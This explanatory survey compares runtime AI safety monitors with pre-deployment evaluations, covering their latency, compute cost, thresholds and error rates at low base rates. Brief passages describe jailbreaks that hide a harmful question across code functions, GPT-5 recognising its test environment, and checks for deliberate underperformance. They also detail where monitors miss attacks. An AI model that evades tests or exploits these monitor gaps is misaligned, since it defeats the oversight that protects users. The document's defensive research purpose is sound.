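# Runtime safety monitors and pre-deployment evaluations: accuracy and latency in classifiers that run at inference speed

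## What runtime monitors and pre-deployment evaluations each do

A runtime monitor is a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) that judges a language model's incoming requests or its answers while people are using the model. It can block an answer, escalate the case to a slower check, or just log it. A pre-deployment evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside group runs on a model and its safeguards before release. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring work at Google DeepMind. They add monitors because they judge that current training to refuse dangerous requests is not robust enough on its own.

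A runtime monitor has milliseconds, or at most a few seconds, to produce a result, while a pre-deployment evaluation can run for weeks. Whether this time limit makes monitors too inaccurate to rely on depends on what a monitor has to do and when.

### The path of one request

Language models read and write tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. The model maps each token in a prompt to a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers that transform them. *From Attention to Disaggregation* (2025), a history of how engineers serve these models, describes this process. One trip through the whole stack is called a forward pass, and the intermediate vectors that the layers compute are called activations, or hidden states.

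The model first processes the entire prompt in a single parallel forward pass, called prefill, which ends with the first token of the answer (*InferScale*, 2026). It then generates the remaining tokens one at a time, each with another pass. Users therefore notice two delays, the wait for the first token and the gap between later ones. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) puts typical reading speed at about six tokens a second. It also reports that in 2024 traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud, the median conversational prompt had 928 tokens and the median answer had 41. A monitor that reads prompts therefore usually has far more text to process than one that reads answers.

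A monitor can act at several points along this path. The earliest is before prefill, when the guarded model (the model whose traffic the monitor checks) has not yet started processing the prompt. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that screens prompts at this point. The filter needs no access to the guarded model's internals, so it can work with any model, including one that another company hosts. However, it can base its decision only on the prompt.

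Once prefill has run, a small classifier called an activation probe can read the guarded model's activations. In Kramár and colleagues' set-up, the probe scores the activations from the prompt's forward pass, and if the score is high, the system can trigger a safeguard instead of continuing to generate. The probe adds very little computation because the guarded model has already computed the activations. However, a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on.

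Runtime monitors can also check the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, uses a classifier that first judges the prompt alone and then rechecks the conversation after each batch of tokens in the answer. It rechecks because attackers had hidden a harmful question by scattering its words across functions in a piece of computer code. A classifier reading only the prompt missed the attack, but it often became detectable once the model started putting the pieces back together.

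A developer can also hold back a finished answer until the monitor has checked it. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reserves this option for flagged users of OpenAI's programming interface; in other cases, OpenAI may run the monitor during generation and interrupt the answer. When the model is an agent, meaning that it uses software tools to carry out a task, the monitor should check each tool call before it runs, because a call can change something outside the conversation. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that each check takes about 600 milliseconds on AgentDojo, a suite of agent tasks. With an average of 4.22 calls per task, the checks took 2.53 seconds, or 7.24% of the total task time. An agent's owner may hardly notice a 600-millisecond pause, though a chat user might well resent one before every answer.

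### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers do not produce a yes or a no directly. They produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a flag. For the probes of Kramár and colleagues the rule is

$$\text{flag if } \sigma(f(X)+b) > \tau$$

where *X* stands for the activations of all the tokens in the prompt, *f* is a function that training has fitted to turn them into one number, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The threshold is τ. In the simplest version, *f* multiplies each token's activations by a fixed set of weights, adds up the products, and averages over the tokens. A guard model, which is a separate language model or text encoder that acts as a safety classifier, can use a score and a threshold in the same way. Some guard models instead answer in words, and then there is no threshold to adjust.

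Suppose testers give a monitor 1,100 requests whose correct labels they already know. The counts here are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 20 harmless requests in the "flagged" column are false positives, so the false positive rate is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The 10 harmful requests that got through are false negatives, so the false negative rate is 10%. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the monitor caught, here 90%. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, here 90 out of 110, or about 82%. Many papers combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is about 0.86. Unlike recall, precision depends on the mix of requests in the test, and it drops sharply when harmful requests are rare.

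Raising the threshold would cut the false alarms but let more harmful requests through. Developers set it differently depending on which mistake they consider worse. Kramár and colleagues, whose monitor detects help with cyberattacks, chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of errors: a false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about security 2. OpenAI, by contrast, accepted lower precision in its monitor for biological weapons in exchange for high recall. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of most of the classifiers they compared so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then counted successful attacks. Matching the refusal rates makes the comparison fairer, because almost any classifier can reach high recall if there is no limit on how much it flags.

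The refusal rate is the share of all traffic, harmful and harmless, that the safeguard finally blocks. It is easy to confuse with the false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system would have refused 0.05% of production queries, while Anthropic's blog post about the same system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two descriptions agree only if nearly everything the system flagged was harmless.

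### How the two kinds of check differ

Runtime monitors return results much faster than pre-deployment evaluations. *RealGuard* (2026) reports guard models that reach a verdict in 27 to 57 milliseconds, the slowest of which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, usually used to measure its size). METR, a research nonprofit that looks for catastrophic risks in advanced models, spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5's reasoning version before release. The developer waits for an evaluation, whereas a monitor delays a user or an agent halfway through a task. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) treats the end of testing as a decision problem in which every further test takes time and money, but stopping early leaves some kinds of failure undiscovered. The paper's procedure puts an upper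 bound on the risk from failures that testers have not yet seen.

Pre-deployment evaluations use inputs that evaluators choose, while runtime monitors must handle whatever arrives. OpenAI measured sycophancy (a model's habit of flattering its users) in both settings. On a fixed set of test messages, the main GPT-5 model scored nearly three times better than its predecessor. On real traffic, in early trials, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Both measurements showed improvement, but such measurements may not always agree. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists what a test set cannot anticipate: data that drift over time, users who change their behaviour in response to the system, and unintended uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that safeguards become less predictable when models interact with other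 models and tools. Models can also pick up on differences between test inputs and real ones. METR found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested, and in one run it correctly identified the exact test environment.

Evaluations also affect larger decisions than monitors do. They can change whether, when and in what form a company releases a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several weeks in which the company delayed parts of the development and release of its GPT-6 Astra model while it strengthened and tested protections against cyber misuse. A monitor's decision affects a single answer or task. If OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions by Astra pauses a task, a ChatGPT user may have to review the action before continuing, while in the API the task stops.

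When an evaluation misses a dangerous flaw, the flaw reaches every user, and when it raises a false alarm, it delays a whole release. A monitor's false alarm interrupts one person's legitimate work. The effect of a miss can be just as limited, but attackers search for jailbreaks, which are phrasings that get past the safeguards, and a jailbreak that works once may work on many other questions. A single gap in a monitor can therefore do as much damage as a failed evaluation.

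Timing also limits evaluations. METR pointed out that some of the risks it was looking for, such as theft of the model, arise before public release, so the best time for precautions had already passed when METR received access. Perhaps in response to problems like this, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

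Runtime monitors and pre-deployment evaluations complement each other, since evaluators also test the monitors. For the monitor that guards GPT-5 against biological misuse, OpenAI published a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647. It measured these on a deliberately hard set of borderline cases, plus attacks that an earlier version had missed, so they are a poor guide to the monitor's performance on ordinary traffic. The figures also come from an earlier product that used the same monitor. OpenAI did not repeat the measurement for GPT-5, although outside testers did attack the new system. Cunningham and colleagues tested their monitor more extensively. Red-teamers, people who try to break a safeguard in order to measure it, made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability. The team then ran the system for a month in shadow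 deployment, recording its decisions on live traffic without enforcing them.

Shadow deployment combines the real inputs of runtime monitoring with the low stakes of a test. It fits the view in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) that evaluation before and after release forms a continuum. Evaluations can also use monitors. METR used one built on a smaller OpenAI model to search 789 of METR's own test runs for signs that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming.

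### The argument from speed to unreliability

If monitors have to work much faster than evaluations, it is natural to suspect that they must also perform worse. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) states a version of this worry, saying that guard models that write out their reasoning are clearly more accurate than those that classify in one pass, but are too slow and expensive for busy services. The full argument has four premises.

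1. **To prevent harm, a monitor must decide before the answer or action takes effect.** The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes monitoring in these terms, as a way to intervene before a system causes harm. Evidence that slower checks also prevent the harm in question would refute the premise. OpenAI, for one, expects a would-be bioweapon maker to need weeks or months of persistent probing, which leaves time to find the account and ban it.

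2. **Within that time, and at a bearable cost, the monitor must be far smaller than the guarded model.** Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service, and *Reflex-Guard* (2026) adds that a slow filter degrades the user's experience. A developer that ran a monitor of similar size on all its traffic, at a price and speed its customers accepted, would be a counterexample. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers "with significant compute cost", which hints that budgets can stretch, though the company's overview gives neither the size of the monitor nor the bill.

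3. **Smaller classifiers make more errors.** To refute this, a small classifier would have to match a large one on the same test, attacks included, at the same false positive rate. The early signs are mixed. In the cyberattack tests of Kramár and colleagues, Google's mid-sized Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.04% and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21%, but the smallest of the three, Flash Lite, was well behind at 3.71%. The comparison that Sai and colleagues draw is about written reasoning, which is a different thing from size, and the argument tends to run the two together.

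4. **At the scale of deployment, those errors make filtering unreliable.** A 2% false positive rate, as in the table above, means about 20,000 false alarms in every million harmless requests. A system that kept both false alarms and misses low on real traffic would refute the premise. The 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured goes some way towards the false-alarm half of that. The misses are much harder to count, since a harmful request that slips past a monitor leaves no flag behind for anyone to check.

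## The latency and compute budgets of a runtime classifier

The first two premises of the argument from speed concern latency and compute, which are separate constraints. A monitor's latency is the delay it adds before the user sees text or an agent acts. Its compute overhead is the extra computation it needs, as a share of what the guarded model uses. A developer can often reduce one without changing the other, so a monitor with a tight latency limit doesn't necessarily need a small classifier.

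### Delay and computation

*Scaling LLM Inference via Parallelism* (2026) points out that a server tuned to produce the first token quickly is not necessarily the fastest at generating the rest of the answer. Monitors also divide their time between prefill and generation. A classifier that reads a prompt and emits a one-token verdict does nearly all its work in prefill, while a guard model that writes out its reasoning must also generate that text.

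Average latency hides the slow calls, so engineers also report percentiles. Half of all calls finish within the median, or P50, while 10% take longer than the P90 and 1% take longer than the P99. Even rare slow calls can affect many conversations, because each conversation contains many checks. A conversation with 20 exchanges has 40 checks if the classifier checks every prompt and answer. If slow calls occur independently, there is about a one in three chance that at least one of the 40 will be among the slowest 1%.

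To see how delay and computation come apart, suppose that the guarded model needs 300 milliseconds to produce its first token and the monitor needs 60. (These numbers are invented.) If the monitor runs first, the user waits 360 milliseconds. If both start together and the server holds back the first token until the monitor has finished, the user waits 300. In general, the added delay is

$$D_{\text{before}} = T_m \qquad\text{or}\qquad D_{\text{parallel}} = \max(0,\; T_m - T_1)$$

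where *T<sub>m</sub>* is the monitor's running time and *T*<sub>1</sub> is the guarded model's time to first token. The parallel check adds no delay as long as it finishes first. But the monitor does the same computation in both arrangements, and the developer pays for it in both.

If a monitor doesn't have its own hardware and shares a chip with the guarded model, it could slow down other people's answers, even if its own user notices nothing. In an experiment in *Tool Waiting and Re-arrival in Compile-Time-Static LLM Serving* (2026), four sessions were generating text when a new prompt arrived at the same server. Processing the new prompt delayed the other sessions, and longer prompts caused larger spikes in delay.

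Batching also reduces the compute used per request but can increase latency. Accelerators, the chips that run these models, work more efficiently when they process many requests together. *COGNIT-Guard* reports that an 8-billion-parameter classifier took 45.8 milliseconds for a single prompt and 6.64 milliseconds per prompt in batches of 64. The lower figure measures accelerator time per prompt. If the whole batch finishes together, each of the 64 users waits about 425 milliseconds.

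A classifier that needs little computation can still cause a noticeable delay. *PGuard* (2026) describes a small one built into the guarded model's forward pass. Most of the delay it can add arises during prefill, because a straightforward version updates its running summary one token at a time instead of in parallel. To reduce this delay, the paper proposes processing the prompt in chunks, computing scores only at the positions where the system will use them, and letting the guarded model continue without waiting for each score.

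### Estimating the extra computation

A common rule of thumb is that a forward pass takes 2*N* operations per token for a model with *N* parameters, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Cunningham and colleagues use this rule from Kaplan and colleagues (2020), leaving out a term that depends on context length. The rule gives about 8 billion operations per token for a model with 4 billion parameters.

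Suppose the guarded model has *N<sub>g</sub>* parameters and handles a prompt of *P* tokens and an answer of *R* tokens. If the monitor has *N<sub>m</sub>* parameters and processes *M* tokens, then

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{2N_m M}{2N_g(P+R)} = \frac{N_m}{N_g}\cdot\frac{M}{P+R}$$

Take a guarded model with 80 billion parameters and a monitor a quarter of that size, with 20 billion. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 400, the guarded model performs about 224 trillion operations. The monitor's overhead depends on how much it reads:

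| What the monitor processes | Tokens | Overhead |
|---|---:|---:|
| The answer only | 400 | 7% |
| The prompt only | 1,000 | 18% |
| The prompt and answer, once each | 1,400 | 25% |
| The prompt, then the whole conversation again after every 100 tokens of the answer | 6,000 | 107% |

The extra overhead in the last row is avoidable. If the monitor caches its intermediate results, it only has to process the new tokens at each recheck, and the overhead falls back to 25%.

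A monitor's instructions also add to its compute budget. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for Uber's customer-facing agents that blocks attacks and, if an agent's owner chooses, requests outside the agent's job. Fixed instructions make up about 93% of the tokens the classifier receives, so without caching it would process roughly 14 tokens for every token of actual traffic. At that ratio, even a monitor a quarter the size of the guarded model would use several times as much computation as that model does on the same text.

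In a mixture-of-experts model, *N* is much smaller than the advertised size because each token passes through only a few of the model's parts. Uber's classifier, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for any one token, so the rule gives 6 billion operations per token instead of 60 billion. The server still needs enough memory for all 30 billion parameters. Premise 2, which holds that a monitor must be far smaller than the guarded model, therefore needs to specify either total parameters or parameters used per token, because a classifier can have many parameters and still need little compute per token.

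Latency also isn't proportional to the number of operations. *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) shows that, for several models, prefill time stays nearly flat for prompts of up to a few hundred tokens, while the chip still has spare capacity, and then rises roughly linearly with prompt length. Halving a short prompt therefore halves the operations but saves hardly any time. During generation, the bottleneck is usually how fast the chip can read the model's parameters from memory.

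Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers are a real case to compare with the worked example. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers. They built both from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and estimated the overhead at 23.7%. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives a similar figure, about 25%, for using Haiku as a filter for Sonnet. The 23.7% figure is close to the quarter-size example, but this may be partly a coincidence, because Sharma and colleagues used estimated costs per token rather than parameter counts. They applied those costs to a random sample of queries from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and assumed efficient caching.

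On 5,000 sampled conversations, their classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues later quoted 0.38% as the system's refusal rate, but the original figure is the increase over Sonnet's refusal rate without the classifiers.

An earlier prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers built from the same model. With a monitor as large as the guarded model, the formula gives an overhead of about 100%. The prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, mainly because its design and thresholds prioritized robustness. Anthropic switched to Haiku to reduce overhead, so in this case compute requirements did lead a developer to use a smaller monitor. These figures are now out of date, as Anthropic puts the overhead of the successor system, which uses its larger classifier only for suspicious exchanges, at roughly 1%.

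### The deadline at each point

A check that runs before the guarded model reads the prompt adds its whole running time to the wait for the first token. *Reflex-Guard* sets a limit of 100 milliseconds for real-time applications, and *COGNIT-Guard* gives a typical target of under 50. Both are engineering targets rather than measurements of how long users will wait. Pal and colleagues based their target on the application, giving the monitor a fixed fraction of the total response time, which came to under 100 milliseconds at the 90th percentile. But checking at this stage saves computation, because the guarded model never processes a blocked request.

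The deadline for a check that runs in parallel is the guarded model's time to first token. A monitor as large as the guarded model, reading the same prompt on equivalent hardware, should finish its prefill at about the same time, so its one-token verdict would be ready roughly when the first token of the answer is. Latency therefore gives the developer little reason to choose a smaller monitor, but cost gives a strong one, since a monitor of equal size doubles the computation for prefill. Premise 2 is thus much better supported as a claim about money than about time.

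Parallel checks work better for chat than for agents. A server can hold back text until the verdict arrives, but an agent may have called a tool by then. Pal and colleagues therefore make the agent wait for the verdict on each request before it starts.

During generation, the monitor has to keep up with the model. Its delay can be measured in practice by how many tokens reach the user before the server stops the answer. In the red-teaming of Anthropic's first prototype, a mistake in the deployment code let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. This briefly looked like a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every question in a domain, although the classifier was working correctly. A user would take about 21 seconds to read 128 tokens at the speed Agrawal and colleagues give, six tokens a second. The median answer in their Azure data is a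 third of that length, so many answers would have reached users in full.

How long a check can take before a tool call depends on the task. The 600 milliseconds per check that *StepGuard* reports would be tolerable for an agent that sorts email, but too slow for one that handles road traffic warnings. In *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Dewangan and Msahli (2026) guard a language model that summarises messages between vehicles and roadside equipment. A rule-based filter, a small classifier, the language model and a final check on its output must together take no more than 150 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, so a slower language model would leave less time for the checks. They report a total of 118 milliseconds on simulated data. The system does not handle collision avoidance, where deadlines are even tighter.

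A server can check a finished answer before or after releasing it. Uber's output monitor holds the answer until the check is done, so the user waits for both the last token and the check. That wait is a minor nuisance for a 41-token reply and a serious one for a long report. If the server releases the answer first, the user doesn't wait for the check, so the monitor can take longer, although its computation still costs money. The deadline then depends on how soon harm could follow. An agent can send a payment to a fraudster in a second, while the bioweapon maker OpenAI has in mind would need weeks. Premise 1, that a monitor must decide before the answer or action takes effect, is convincing for the payment but weak for the bioweapon project, provided that someone reviews the flags and acts on them.

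### Three measured systems

Pal and colleagues tested several models against their 100-millisecond target. Models accessed through the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs could not meet it consistently because of network and serving delays. The smallest model they tested on Uber's own servers, with 3 billion parameters, had a median latency of 81 milliseconds but blocked between a third and a half of legitimate requests. The team chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had a median latency of 95 milliseconds. They run it in an 8-bit number format, which uses less memory than the usual 16-bit format, and it outputs a single token, "allow" or "block".

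The deadline may have reduced the share of attacks detected. Qwen3-VL-30B let through 7% of a set of attacks, compared with 15% for the chosen model, but its median latency was 150 milliseconds. It also blocked more legitimate requests (1 to 4%, against at most 1%), so some of its advantage on attacks may just reflect a stricter cut-off.

In a later load test on a single accelerator, the chosen model had a median latency of 19 to 25 milliseconds, down from 95 during model selection, and a P90 of 57 to 61 milliseconds. The team estimates that new serving software reduced latency by about 30%. The rest of the drop presumably comes from differences in test conditions, since the later figures exclude network and application time. The P99 passed 100 milliseconds once the load reached 30 requests a second, which the target permits because it applies only to the P90. The system also limits its slowest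 calls by rejecting prompts longer than 4,096 tokens before they reach the classifier. This rule rejects 2.1% of production traffic, surely including some harmless requests.

*Reflex-Guard* uses a much smaller model, a text encoder with 33 million parameters. The encoder turns each prompt into a list of 384 numbers, which a simple statistical classifier scores. With logistic regression as the classifier, the components took 38 milliseconds in total, 35 of them in the encoder. The full pipeline had a median of 41 milliseconds, a mean of 53 and a P99 of 326. The extra time includes data conversion, irregular scheduling on the chip and pauses while the software frees memory, and a smaller model would not fix any of these. The test used only 100 prompts, so the P99 depends on one or two very slow calls.

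The paper's headline claim of 95.9% recall at 37.6 milliseconds end to end also needs correcting. It combines the recall of one classifier with the time of another, and the 37.6 milliseconds covers only the components. For the classifier with the best recall, the paper gives a mean end-to-end latency of 69.8 milliseconds in one table and 52.9 in another.

*COGNIT-Guard* first runs decision trees on word statistics on a CPU, then sends uncertain cases to a 322-million-parameter encoder on a Huawei Ascend 910C accelerator. The first stage took 38.9 milliseconds, longer than the encoder's 21.8, although it was meant to be light. The mean latency over 130 prompts was 41.6 milliseconds. Seven prompts went through both stages and took 89.5 milliseconds on average, including 28.8 to pass the request between the stages.

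| System | Hardware | What the timing covers | Median | Slow calls |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pal and colleagues | One unnamed accelerator | One model call, without network time, at 5 to 50 requests a second | 19–25 ms | P99: 77–104 ms |
| *Reflex-Guard*, logistic regression | Nvidia Tesla T4 | Whole pipeline, 100 prompts, one at a time | 41 ms | P99: 326 ms |
| *COGNIT-Guard*, both stages | Intel Xeon and Huawei Ascend 910C | Server time, 130 prompts | 39 ms | P95: 76 ms |

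The latencies in this table can't be used to rank the systems, because the chips, prompts and load differed, and the teams started and stopped the clock at different points. Even a single component can have several valid latencies. The first stage of *COGNIT-Guard* takes 85 milliseconds if it also gathers evidence for a human auditor, 39 in live use, and 10.5 if the word statistics are already available. Its encoder takes 48 milliseconds from a cold start, more than twice as long as when it is warmed up.

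Published latencies for classifiers of the same size vary just as widely. Among models with 8 billion parameters, the guard model in *RealGuard* took 57 milliseconds, Pal and colleagues measured 170 milliseconds for a general-purpose model, and *Reflex-Guard* lists 255 milliseconds for Meta's Llama Guard 2. To compare classifiers' speeds, a developer has to run them on the same machine, with the same prompts and under the same load. Uber's selection test comes closest to that. Its 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model was faster than the ordinary models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

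## Accuracy when harmful requests are rare

The last two premises of the argument from speed are about errors, which developers usually count on test sets where harmful items are common, but harmful requests are rare in live traffic. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume that harmful prompts are a negligible share of production traffic. For such traffic, an accurate monitor catches most harmful requests at a false positive rate its users will tolerate, so judging it requires both its detection rate and its false positive rate.

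### From error rates to flags

Suppose a service handles *N* exchanges, and a share π of them is harmful. This share is the base rate. A monitor with recall *r* and false positive rate *f* raises *N*π*r* correct flags and *N*(1 − π)*f* false ones. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, and *N* cancels out:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

In an invented example, a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05% correctly flags 90 exchanges and wrongly flags about 5,000. Its precision is 90 out of about 5,090, or 1.8%, even though it lets 99.95% of harmless exchanges through.

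Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth, with the same recall, would leave 500 false alarms and raise precision from 1.8% to about 15%. Perfect recall at the original false positive rate would raise precision only to 2.0%. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million for half the flags to be correct, and testers would need hundreds of thousands of harmless items to see even a handful of errors at that rate.

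Published precision figures often assume a much higher base rate. *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for rogue AI agents, reports a precision of about 60% for its best monitor, with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate, on a test set where 8.1% of cases are rogue. If one case in 100,000 were rogue, the same monitor would raise about 5,900 false alarms for every correct flag. The choice between two classifiers can also depend on the base rate. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, compares a combination of detectors with a single detector. When 1% of images are synthetic, the combination has a precision of 13%, against 57% for the single detector, because the combination's false positive rate is 9.4 times as high. The study's main results would otherwise favor the combination.

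The harm from low precision depends on what a flag does. If it only blocks an answer, a person with 20 exchanges a day would get a false alarm about once every 100 days on average. False alarms cluster on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so a biologist may get far more of them. If every flag goes to a human reviewer, the staff must read 5,090 conversations a day to find 90 harmful ones. If a flag automatically closes an account, a precision of 1.8% is indefensible. Low precision therefore limits what a developer can safely do with a single flag, but it doesn't by itself show that filtering is unreliable.

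### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

The 15% figure depends on recall staying at 90% when the false positive rate falls. If the developer lowers that rate by raising the threshold, recall falls too, and it falls much further for a weak classifier than for a strong one.

To illustrate, suppose that a classifier's scores for harmless items follow a bell curve, and its scores for harmful items follow a second bell curve of the same width, further up the scale. For the strong classifier the centres are 4.57 standard deviations apart, and for the weak one 3. Using the traffic from the example above:

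| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Recall, strong classifier | Recall, weak classifier |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 500,000 | 99.8% | 91% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 99% | 75% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 90% | 39% |
| 0.005% | 500 | 75% | 19% |

Both classifiers look good at a 5% false positive rate. At 0.05%, the strong one catches 90 of the day's 100 harmful exchanges and the weak one catches 39, with the same number of false alarms. Even the strong classifier catches only 75 when the developer cuts false alarms to 500, so its precision is 13% rather than the 15% it would have if it still caught 90.

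Recall can fall even faster in practice. In the Apple paper *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write out its reasoning before classifying text as safe or unsafe. Across nine safety test sets, it caught 76.9% of unsafe items at its default threshold but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When false positives were held to 1%, recall dropped to 13.8%. On one of the sets, HarmBench, it fell from 89% to zero. A version that answered without reasoning was less accurate overall but kept 40% recall at the 1% limit.

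### What the usual measures hide

Plain accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. In the example, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate. The monitor that catches 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges is only 99.95% accurate because it raises 5,000 false alarms. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) also warns that when most records are harmless, correct decisions on them can keep accuracy high while the predictor misses much of the risk.

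F1 avoids this problem because it excludes correct decisions on harmless items, but on a balanced test set false alarms barely affect it. If half the items are harmful, a classifier with 90% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.947. Raising the false positive rate to 1% lowers F1 only to 0.942, but would increase false alarms on the example's live traffic from 5,000 to 100,000 a day. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, still calls F1 a reliable indicator of correct safety judgements, though it also reports false positive rates.

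A third common measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), doesn't depend on any single threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. But false positive rates below 0.1% cover only a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so performance in that range can change the area by at most 0.001. The strong and weak classifiers in the table have AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.983, yet the strong one catches more than twice as many attacks at a false positive rate of 0.05%.

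*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the classifier with the higher AUROC caught fewer attacks at a low false positive rate. The study tested detectors that read a language model's internal signals on twelve families of published jailbreaks. On Llama 3, a detector called MTK had a mean AUROC of 0.962, compared with 0.938 for a simple probe. At a 5% false positive rate, MTK caught 74% of attacks and the probe 68%. At 1%, MTK caught only 17% and the probe 42%. No internal detector caught more than 42% at that rate on any of the four models tested, even though the attacks were not adapted to the detectors.

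These comparisons also need enough harmless test items. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) measures false alarms on 600 harmless prompts. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.05% would flag 0.3 of them on average, and seeing no false alarms would only rule out rates above about 0.5%. The paper also fixes the threshold at 0.5 for every model. This stops a team from tuning the threshold to favour one model, but each model ends up with a different false positive rate, so their recalls aren't directly comparable.

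### Log-space area under the curve

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues keep the idea of an area but stretch the part of the axis that matters. They plot recall against the logarithm of the false positive rate, from 0.001 to 0.1. Scaled so that a perfect classifier gets 1, the measure is

$$A_{\log} = \frac{1}{\ln 100}\int_{0.001}^{0.1} \frac{r(f)}{f}\,df$$

where *r*(*f*) is the recall at the threshold that gives a false positive rate of *f*. Dividing by *f* makes each tenfold step count equally, so the range from 0.1% to 1% has the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%. On an ordinary axis the upper range would count ten times as much. The strong classifier in the table scores about 0.98 on this measure and the weak one 0.74, a much clearer difference than 0.999 against 0.983.

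The post uses a range of false positive rates because recall at a single rate is too noisy. With 1,000 harmless test items, a false positive rate of 0.1% depends on the single highest-scoring item. Recall can also change sharply between nearby rates. Tehabsim and colleagues report that on Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of one jailbreak family at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%.

Log-space area has a weakness too, because half of it comes from false positive rates between 1% and 10%. Those rates would be far too high for a monitor that blocks answers, though they can suit one that only passes cases to a second check. The range also goes no lower than 0.1%, which is twice the rate in the worked example. However, the post's harmless test items include many borderline prompts, which should trigger more false alarms than typical traffic, so a rate of 1% on that test could correspond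 to a much lower one in use. The post's comparisons of classifier sizes rely on this measure, so they share its strength and its weakness.

### Thresholds set on real conversations

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues) compares most of its classifiers at the same refusal rate, 0.1% of WildChat conversations. A developer can set such a threshold without labels by scoring a large sample of the conversations and choosing the cut-off at which the classifier refuses one in 1,000. On the example's traffic, this rate would mean about 10,000 refusals a day.

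For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without an account, to people who agreed to share their chats. At least one of two toxicity classifiers flagged 10.46% of user messages, and both flagged 3.73%. *Trust No Bot* (2024) points out that this collection method may attract sensitive or disallowed requests. Because WildChat contains some harmful requests, a 0.1% refusal rate on it may include correct refusals and is not quite a 0.1% false positive rate. The difference is probably small for a monitor that looks for weapons, because 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as toxic were sexual. For a monitor of sexual content, using the refusal rate as the false positive rate would be badly wrong.

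The version of the dataset also matters, because a threshold that produces a 0.1% refusal rate on one release may produce a different rate on another. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a later release has 3.2 million conversations after the removal of 1.54 million toxic ones.

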